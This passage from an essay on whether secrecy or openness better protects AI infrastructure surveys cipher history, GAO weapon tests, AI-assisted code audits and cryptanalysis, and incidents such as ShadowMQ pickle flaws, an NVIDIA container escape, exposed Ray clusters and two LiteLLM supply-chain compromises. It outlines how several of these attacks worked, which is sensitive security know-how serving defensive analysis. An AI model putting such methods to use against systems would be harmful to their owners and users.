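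Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Claude models to examine 349 codebases from 33 British public bodies, and found problems in two thirds of them. In one, the Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft login credential on public view for 18 months, which gave access to all of the agency's SharePoint sites, where staff store documents. The agency got a useful audit from an outsider, but anyone else could have found the credential in that time. The remedy was to replace the credential, since closing the repository would have left it in every copy.

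Public bodies can also share audits among themselves. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes hackathons in which government teams used AI to search public repositories and produced 407 findings, including flaws that could have let an attacker bypass a login or run their own code. The organisers plan to extend the work to closed code, so departments may be able to share some of the cost without publishing anything.

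*When AI leaves the lab* reports that the organisers met the same bottleneck as open source maintainers, because agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them. An owner with a long list of unfixed flaws gains little from another audit, but an attacker can still exploit any of those flaws.

Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, predicted on the panel with Pumfleet that the best models would get more expensive while year-old ones became very cheap. The makers of widely used infrastructure would then have to pay a lot for the best defence, and small projects could not afford it. Pennarun advised keeping small internal tools off the public internet. Tailscale sells private networks, so it benefits from this advice, but restricting access does protect a program even if attackers have its code.

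### When closing code is reasonable

Software that detects fraud is a good candidate for an exception. Suppose a public body automatically checks any claim above a certain amount. If the code were public, a dishonest claimant could find the amount and submit a series of claims just below it. Without the code, the claimant would have to find the limit by trial and error and risk getting caught each time. The body could still keep the amount in a private file and publish the rest. GDS already expects teams to leave security thresholds and internal network addresses out of public repositories if publishing them would make an attack much easier.

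A similar threat model is hard to write for the NHS's public toolkit for building web pages, because much of that code reaches every visitor's browser anyway. NHS England's order applied to such code by default, along with statistical scripts and technical standards. According to Kimmich and John, NHS England published no threat model. Cal.com has a better case for closing its code, because it holds customers' private data and the newly closed code includes rewritten versions of the most sensitive parts. Whether its customers are safer depends on how much it now spends on finding and fixing flaws in its software.

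An owner might also want to hide a serious flaw while fixing it. If it runs the software on its own servers, it can do this without closing the repository, by installing the fix there first and publishing the change afterwards.

Temporarily closing source code could give its owner time to prepare for stronger models, though probably not much. Kimmich and John cite a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. An owner who closes code because of a restricted model such as Mythos may therefore have only a few months to fix its flaws before many more people can search for them with similarly capable models.

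## Secret and public designs in military security

Armed forces have kept some designs secret for decades, and both sides of the dispute cite military practice. Supporters of secrecy point to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified communications and has long used unpublished ciphers. Supporters of openness reply that Kerckhoffs was writing for an army, and that the NSA now lets officials protect top secret files with published ciphers. Both sides describe the agency accurately, but its secret ciphers come with other protections that few companies could copy.

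### What stands behind the NSA's secret ciphers

The NSA calls its unpublished ciphers Suite A. It certifies the equipment that uses them, known as Type 1, and controls who may hold it. It also employs many mathematicians who can try to break a cipher before anyone relies on it.

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) suggests how good these reviewers were. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s, and the NSA examined it. Its lookup tables were public, but the reasons for choosing them were secret, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which follows how a small difference between two messages changes as a cipher scrambles them. The DES tables resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, later explained that the team had known about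 the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

A group of experts working in secret was therefore more than 15 years ahead of public experts. But the NSA had persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. The agency collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American secrets, so it had reasons both to want a strong civilian cipher and to oppose one. A company that reviews its own server doesn't have this conflict, but its reviewers are seldom as skilled as the NSA's.

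The military plans for the loss of its cipher machines even when the ciphers are secret. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship with cipher machines on board. The US Navy kept using the same types because an enemy who had a machine still needed the current keys. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had recently begun selling keys to the Soviet Union, and his spy ring continued until 1985. The keys let the Soviets read a great many messages. Once a ship was lost, the secrecy of the design added little, and the system's security depended on the keys, as Kerckhoffs had said it should.

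The users of these ciphers are also few and under orders, as in Swire's military paradigm. A company with a bespoke inference server can match the small group of users and perhaps the locked rooms, but it will find the reviewers much harder to match. Proposals to guard AI data centres under military-grade rules have the same difficulty.

### Skipjack after declassification

The NSA's cipher Skipjack offers a rare chance to compare secret review with public review of the same design. The agency developed it for the Clipper chip, which the government announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen. The NSA classified the cipher and put it in tamper-resistant hardware.

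Few people wanted to trust a cipher they could not inspect, so the government let five outside experts examine it. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut and concluded that its strength did not depend on secrecy. The government kept the design secret to stop manufacturers from building compatible devices that left out the government's copy of the key.

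The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* the next day, after several hours of analysis. Skipjack combines pieces of data with 320 simple operations called XORs. A week later, the same group had an attack on a version with three of these XORs removed. According to *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), an attacker who can get 512 chosen messages encrypted needs only about a million steps to break this version.

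Skipjack scrambles each message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers measure progress by how many rounds they can attack. They had reached 31 by 12 October, when Metzger (1998), in *New papers from Eli Biham*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) gives the attack in full. It relies on the fact that some differences between two messages can never lead to certain differences several rounds later. The attacker collects encrypted pairs, guesses part of the key and works backwards. A guess that would produce an impossible difference must be wrong, and eliminating enough wrong guesses leaves the right key.

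This was only slightly faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys, and nobody has published a shortcut against all 32 rounds. The NSA and the five experts were therefore right that the cipher was sound. But outsiders needed less than four months to discover how small its safety margin was, which users would have liked to know in 1993. The NSA may have known this all along and judged one spare round enough.

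The rest of the Clipper system proved weaker than its cipher, Skipjack. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average. The user could then keep the strong encryption while preventing investigators from recovering the key. Blaze did not need to know how Skipjack worked, because he could experiment with a device that contained it.

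### Public ciphers for classified data

The replacement for DES came from an open competition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs in 1997, and cryptographers spent about three years attacking one another's entries. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. In June 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, allowing any of its three key lengths for secret data but requiring 192 or 256 bits for top secret data.

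The approval covered only the cipher. The NSA still had to review and certify each product that used it, since a programmer can implement a strong cipher badly. AES was also reviewed in secret as well as in public. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, mentions that it has withstood substantial non-public testing by the NSA. The example of AES therefore supports publishing a design, but it gives little reason to do without expert staff.

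The NSA later approved ordinary commercial products as well, under a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. A customer picks products from an approved list and configures them according to one of the NSA's reference designs. The design for stored data, as the NSA describes it, protects information up to top secret with public ciphers and two independent layers of encryption, so someone who steals a laptop has to defeat both layers.

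Sigma Defense, a contractor that builds such systems, calls this the "Rule of Two" and says that each layer comes from a different accredited vendor. If both layers used the same program, one flaw could defeat both, so the benefit depends on how much the two products differ. A single device can hold both layers. An article in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems describes a small data recorder with one layer in hardware and another in software, and presents it as a cheaper alternative to Type 1 equipment.

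NSA policy makes the programme the first option to consider. Speed was an important reason for it. The agency says a commercial system can be in use within months, while government-built equipment takes years. The NSA still supplies its own equipment where nothing else will do. Its policy therefore shows that it considers layered public designs good enough for top secret data, but not that it considers them stronger than its secret ones. Whether public designs are good enough matters more to an AI company than whether they are stronger, because it can buy the commercial products but not Suite A.

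### TETRA and the missing 48 bits

TETRA is a radio standard that police, armed forces and operators of power grids and railways use in many countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of it in 1995, but gave the ciphers only to manufacturers who promised to keep them secret. The ciphers stayed secret for more than 25 years.

Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, bought a TETRA radio and extracted the ciphers from it. In 2023 they reported that one of them, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting. An attacker therefore only has to search the 32-bit keys, which cuts the work by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The table assumes a computer that tries 100 million keys a second.

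| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 380 million years |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 23 years |
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 43 seconds |

Midnight Blue's attack took about a minute on ordinary hardware. The researchers called the reduction of the 80-bit key to an effective 32 bits a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Whichever account is right, secrecy kept customers from learning how weak the key was. The secrecy gave much less protection against a foreign intelligence service, which could buy a radio and take it apart as Midnight Blue did.

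Users who worried about TEA1 could add a second, end-to-end layer of encryption. In August 2025 the same researchers reported that one such product used AES with a 128-bit key but cut the effective key to 56 bits. At the rate in the table, 10,000 computers could try every such key in 20 hours. The researchers also found ways to insert false voice messages and replay old ones. AES is public and strong, but the weakness was in the manufacturer's design around it, which customers could not inspect.

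ETSI changed its policy after the 2023 findings. That October its technical committee agreed to publish all the ciphers that protect TETRA's radio link, including newer ones meant to replace the originals. The decision did not cover the end-to-end designs, which come from an industry association.

Skipjack and TEA1 were both secret for years, but TEA1 turned out to be much weaker. The NSA's reviewers wanted Skipjack to resist attack and could tell whether it did. Somebody deliberately made TEA1 weak, so more review by the same people would not have helped. Customers could not tell from outside whether the secret cipher they were buying was strong or deliberately weak.

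### Tests of custom-built weapons

Weapon systems are a closer match for bespoke AI infrastructure than ciphers are, because they contain a lot of software written for one customer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed tests of them in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* in 2018. Between 2012 and 2017, it found, military testers routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development. The testers often used fairly simple tools:

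- A team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day.
- Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.
- On one system, testers made a message appear on the operators' screens that told them to insert two quarters to continue.
- The makers of one system had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found.

Some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic and believed their systems were secure. Testers do sometimes start with access that a foreign attacker would have to gain first. But they work for days or weeks under rules that limit what they may break, while a hostile state can prepare for years, so the tests could just as easily understate the danger.

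GAO did not test commercial systems in the same way, so its review cannot show that custom-built ones are worse. Several of the failures had nothing to do with custom design. For example, some weapons included commercial or open source software that still had its default password, which anyone could look up on the internet. But the results are strong evidence that being rare, expensive and classified does not make a system hard to break into. The owners received few reports of flaws from outsiders and did not always act on internal reports.

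In a 2021 follow-up, GAO looked at contracts for five weapon programmes and found that three had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A supplier has little reason to pay for protection that its customer has not asked for. The Pentagon's operational test office, which independently oversees tests of major weapons, including their resistance to cyberattack, has also lost staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left it with 46 people, about half as many as before. Outside volunteers can't replace the lost testers on classified systems.

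### Open source and isolation

The Defense Department's general software policy favours shared components. In a January 2022 memo, its chief information officer told programmes to adopt existing government or open source software first, to buy commercial software if that won't do, and to write something new only if neither is adequate. According to a 2009 department memo, broad public review finds defects that a small core team might miss.

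The 2022 memo also sets out two dangers. The first is that an adversary could insert malicious code into an open source project that the military uses. The XZ backdoor, two years later, was an attack of this kind, and a programme can guard against such attacks by checking the code it takes in. The second is that careless publication of the department's own code could reveal important innovations. A programme can guard against this by using open source code without publishing its own additions. The department therefore treats using public code and publishing its own as separate decisions, and an AI company can do the same.

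People who favour unusual technology often mention the computers that pass orders to American nuclear forces. GAO reported in 2016 that this system ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and used eight-inch floppy disks. An Air Force officer in charge of it told the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2019 that nobody could hack a system without an internet address. By then the Air Force had replaced the floppy disks with modern storage because old parts had become hard to find.

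The IBM Series/1 was unusual only because it was old. IBM had sold it commercially, so an adversary could have found a machine and manuals to study. The system's main protection was having no internet connection, which would protect a new computer running public software about as well. An inference server that answers customers over the internet can't use this defense, but its operator can isolate the machines that store spare copies of the model's weights.

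### HAWK, a public design that failed

A weak design can also survive public review for a time. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone builds a large enough one. After two years of public review, NIST (2026) chose HAWK in May as one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition.

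On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it organise the project. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after it was published.

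HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates a simple grid, and the public key reveals only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. Anyone who finds another set with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack in three steps:

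1. From the public key, compute a second grid with half as many dimensions. It contains a short vector that encodes a hidden symmetry of the secret key.
2. Search the second grid for its shortest vectors. A known algorithm does this by solving smaller problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for the version called HAWK-512.
3. Use the symmetry to work out a key that signs as well as the original.

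The table gives the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers provided as a challenge.

| Version | Before | After | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

Anthropic summarises this as halving the key strength, which slightly overstates the drop, since the exponents fell by 28% to 41%. Breaking HAWK-512 would still be far beyond any computer. Larger keys would have restored the old margin but made HAWK uncompetitive, because its appeal was its efficiency.

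The episode reflects poorly on public review, because the components of the attack had already been published. Step 2 uses an algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers. Step 3 uses a method by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, and Pulles also helped design HAWK. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, notes that the team knew most of the components well. Van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and a human reached similar results later the same week.

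The near misses also count in favour of the process. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, so the experts were looking in the right place. The competition exists to find such flaws before a scheme is deployed, and nobody had deployed HAWK. An organisation that had designed the same scheme in private would have had the same flaw and fewer people looking for it. It could have paid for its own AI search, but only if it suspected its experts had missed something.

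Public review also corrected a false alarm. In June, other researchers had proposed a much more powerful attack on HAWK that they believed would stay practical even for large keys. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with help from AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. Ten days after the proposal appeared, Saarinen published an analysis showing that the attack doesn't scale as claimed.

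### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The next discovery concerned cryptography already in use, whereas HAWK was only a candidate. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some current systems. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed on 3 December that it was new and valid.

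Three days after the NSA's warning, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they found the flaws. Neither the companies nor the two governments have named the algorithms.

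Secret algorithms are not a safer choice just because generations of experts failed to notice, or at least to publish, the weakness in these public ones. Sending encrypted messages to strangers requires a mathematical operation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, written before the December announcement, points out that people have found only a handful of suitable problems and that too few experts have studied them. A secret design would probably rely on one of the same few problems and could have the same weakness. The NSA, which has secret ciphers of its own, is telling operators to move to different public standards.

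The companies are keeping an attack secret, whereas with Suite A the design is secret. The case for silence is fairly good, because most users can protect themselves by switching to the new standards without understanding the flaw. But silence also has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes a week of increasingly dire rumours, including fears that banks would soon be defenseless. Organisations with thousands of systems also don't know which to replace first. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those two families protect most older internet connections.

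The secret may not last long either. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third group with a similar model could do the same. The joint statement says that American laboratories are not the only ones. An adversary can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later. Both companies now plan to move to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

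That same week, Anthropic had published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The result offers no practical attack, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NSA has not announced any plan to abandon ML-KEM.

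Otto reads the NSA's advice as giving equal weight to a cipher's strength and the ability to replace it. Owners now need to be able to change a whole algorithm as readily as Kerckhoffs wanted armies to change keys. The advisory tells them to list the cryptography they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. The vendor of a common product can develop the replacement once for all its customers, but the owner of a custom-built system has to pay for the work alone and may first have to find someone who still understands the design.

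## Common components and the flaws they share

The vendor of a common product can fix a flaw for all its customers with one patch, but the flaw also exposes them all at once. Security specialists call a population of identical systems a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. According to the monoculture argument, an organisation is safer running a different product, because attacks prepared for the common one will not work on it.

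In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines that ran Microsoft's database software, reaching most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. That September Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to whole countries, because nearly all their computers could fail in the same way at the same time. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. Several of Microsoft's competitors belonged to the trade association that published the paper.

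This argument is separate from the one for secrecy. Slammer's victims ran closed source software, so hidden code did not protect them. A company with an unpopular open source database was safe from Slammer, even though anyone could read its code.

### Who gains from being different

Suppose 1,000 companies need an inference server, and any server has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that attackers find this year. If all the companies use the same server, there is a 1% chance that attackers can break into all 1,000. If each company writes its own, attackers will almost certainly be able to break into at least one, and typically about ten. The average is ten companies in both cases. Governments have good reason to fear a year in which attackers can break into every company at once, but that is no reason for a single company to write its own server, because its own risk is 1% either way.

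A single company gains from using uncommon software if attackers prefer common targets, as criminals usually do. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and an average victim is worth $500 to a criminal. The criminal needs 100 victims to break even, so server software that only one company uses is not worth attacking. This protection depends on the attack being expensive. If AI tools cut the cost to $400, one average victim would be enough to make a profit.

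A state that wants one company's model weights doesn't need its attack to work on anyone else, so it will study whatever that company runs. A rare system may suit it well, because fewer people have found and fixed its flaws. States also attack common components when that is easier. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open source packages to a North Korean group. An AI company therefore has to prepare for both mass attacks and attacks aimed at it alone, and running uncommon systems helps mainly against mass attacks.

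AI companies use many of the same components. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes AI data centres with a single reference architecture. Its examples include NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects the accelerators in a rack, and InfiniBand-type networks between racks. The draft doesn't measure how many companies use each product, but several recent incidents show how far one flaw in AI software can spread.

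### ShadowMQ

A large model often runs on several machines, and many inference servers use a public library called ZeroMQ to pass messages between them. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and rebuilds the Python object inside it with a tool called pickle. Pickle data can contain commands, which Python runs while it rebuilds the object. The servers received this data over the network and did not check who had sent it. The flaw in the training tool LLaMA-Factory was similar, except that the commands were in a file.

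Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. When its researchers looked at other inference servers, they found nearly identical code that programmers had copied from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and the company Modular had borrowed from both for its own server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) covered its findings that November. By then the projects had responded as follows.

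| Software | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safe format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safe format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None | Still vulnerable |

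Oligo counts the vLLM flaw as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* reports that vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, because the change was "fairly invasive" and the engine was already off by default. They told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. The danger was narrower in vLLM than in some other projects. The flaw affected only models spread over several machines in a particular way, and an attacker first had to control the main machine or redirect its traffic.

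We don't know how many companies were exposed. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, and some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the number of vulnerable AI systems could be much smaller. The potential reach was large, since SGLang's listed users include xAI, LinkedIn and several of the biggest cloud companies.

Copying explains how the flaw spread between projects, but SGLang's later record suggests that programmers also keep choosing pickle on their own because it is convenient. In March 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, described unsafe uses of pickle in two more parts of SGLang, which the maintainers fixed in version 0.5.10. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another unsafe use, which had no patch. The maintainers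 had not replied since CERT/CC contacted them in early April. A third notice, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), followed in July. By then the maintainers had started moving to a safer format, but pickle was still the default.

Cloudflare's private server, Infire, would probably have avoided ShadowMQ, because pickle is a Python module and Infire is written in Rust. A private server written in Python might well have had the flaw, because its programmers would need to send the same kinds of objects between machines and could easily pick the same function. They could also copy the flaw from public code, as Modular's programmers did. Outsiders could not see the copied code, so they would not know to warn the programmers.

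### NVIDIA's containers and exposed Ray clusters

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the programs in a container access to the GPU. In May 2025, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz used a flaw in the toolkit to break out of a container at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full control of the machine. The helper used settings from the container, including one that makes Linux load a chosen file before it runs a program. With three lines of build instructions, an attacker could create a container that included a malicious file and named it in that setting, and the helper would load the file.

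NVIDIA published a warning and a fixed version about two months later. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared machines, because one customer could have reached the others' data and models. A company that ran only containers it had built itself was much safer, even with the same toolkit.

A company that wrote its own toolkit might have avoided this mistake. But it would still need a privileged helper to connect containers to NVIDIA's driver, and a small error in that helper can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A separate sandbox is a more dependable remedy because it can contain the damage from undiscovered flaws.

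Attackers could take over Ray, open source software that divides AI work among many machines, without exploiting a programming mistake. By default, it ran jobs for anyone who could connect, without a password. Researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, answered that this was by design and that users should run Ray only inside a protected network, but many did not. In March 2024 Oligo's researchers reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for about seven months, stealing passwords and using the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In late 2025 they described a new campaign that spread automatically from cluster to cluster, and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet. Ray has since gained an optional login check.

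The attackers were scanning the internet for Ray, so they would probably have missed a custom scheduler that was just as exposed to the internet. That scheduler would still have been open to anyone targeting the company specifically. A firewall in front of Ray would have stopped both kinds of attacker.

### Two attacks through LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open source program that lets a company reach more than a hundred language models through one interface. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index, or PyPI, where it has 15 to 20 million installations a week. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of it.

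The first attack began with Trivy, an open source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software before each release. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and through it they obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM packages. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to the package index. The malware collected passwords and cloud keys and, where it could, tried to install itself on every machine in a cluster. As with the XZ backdoor, reading the public source repository would not have revealed the attack.

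A programmer at the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, without the programmer choosing to install it.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the index blocked the packages after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's operators are in a better position to know. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) identified one victim as Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor said it was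 one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process, but attackers got through the new one in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this attack to a master key that someone had published by accident in May. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence:

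1. On 27 May a developer put a file containing the key in a public repository. The team soon noticed and removed it, but never cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter a system that ran AI agents. There the attacker found a token with full control of all the company's repositories, and used it to steal tokens from two engineers.
3. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike repository named "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI".
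4. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier so that it could release fixes faster, and any two engineers could now approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version within half an hour, and the index blocked it after 1 hour and 43 minutes, somewhat faster than in March. The leaked key was short and easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs's followers recommend for secrets, but nobody replaced it for more than four months.

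Large vendors have had the same trouble. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building AI agents and released two malicious versions in about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

A company with its own private gateway would have had no reason to install LiteLLM as a gateway. It could still have received the malware through another program, as FutureSearch's programmer did, and its own gateway would probably depend on other public packages. However, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), who run LiteLLM, say that companies using its privately distributed enterprise release escaped the October attack.

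A company can get much of this protection more cheaply by listing the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package it uses, so that its machines reject anything else. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March used whatever version was newest. The official LiteLLM container image specified exact versions and was not compromised in March, although the attacker published malicious container images too in October.

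PyPI also suggests waiting, for example by refusing any package less than three days old. Both malicious releases of LiteLLM were gone long before they reached that age. But waiting is dangerous when a new version fixes an urgent flaw. According to SC Media, attackers exploited an unrelated flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure that April, so a company that waited three days for the patch would have been exposed to those attacks for at least the last day and a half. Some update tools therefore skip the waiting period for security fixes.

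### Keeping one product and varying the copies

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Cornell University computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied that the monoculture argument was too simple, because attackers change their methods when one stops working. Replacing one common product with several has different effects on attacks that exploit bad settings, flaws in a program, or misplaced trust.

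Variety can make bad settings more common, since administrators have to learn several systems. With a single system, experts can work out safe settings once and distribute them to everyone. Ray's unsafe default exposed a huge number of users, most of whom a safe default would have protected. Variety also does little to prevent misplaced trust. The LiteLLM attackers needed stolen keys and users who trusted the package's name, and owners of less popular packages can have their keys stolen too.

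Birman and Schneider recommended dealing with flaws in the program itself by keeping the common product and letting a computer vary each copy. Modern operating systems do this by placing a program's parts at random positions in memory each time it starts. Slammer relied on a fixed position, so random placement would have made it fail on most machines. Users still share fixes and experience, and the random arrangement works like a short key that changes with each start. This approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle much better than writing a secret product does.

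Automatic variation would not have prevented ShadowMQ, however, because pickle runs an attacker's commands no matter where its code is in memory. Protecting against that kind of flaw requires programs with different designs, written by different people, and even those may not fail independently.

### Do independent programs fail independently?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

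The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had not copied from each other. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different people made equivalent mistakes on them. For example, some students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer sometimes makes them differ. The recurring misuse of pickle in AI software may be similar, with separate teams choosing the same tempting shortcut.

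Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers cannot assume programs fail independently, though critics of diversity sometimes cite their experiment as if it showed that a second program is useless. Their data support the narrower claim. On average, one of their programs failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a given pair failed together about 13 times. The second program therefore helped a great deal, though much less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

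Random tests are also less demanding than real attacks, because attackers deliberately look for the hard inputs. Records of real vulnerabilities are somewhat encouraging. In 2011 Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues examined about 15 years of records for 11 operating systems and found that many pairs had few vulnerabilities in common. Systems descended from the same code shared more. But someone who finds a flaw in one system may never check whether it exists in another, so the records may miss some shared flaws.

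### Two encryptors in series

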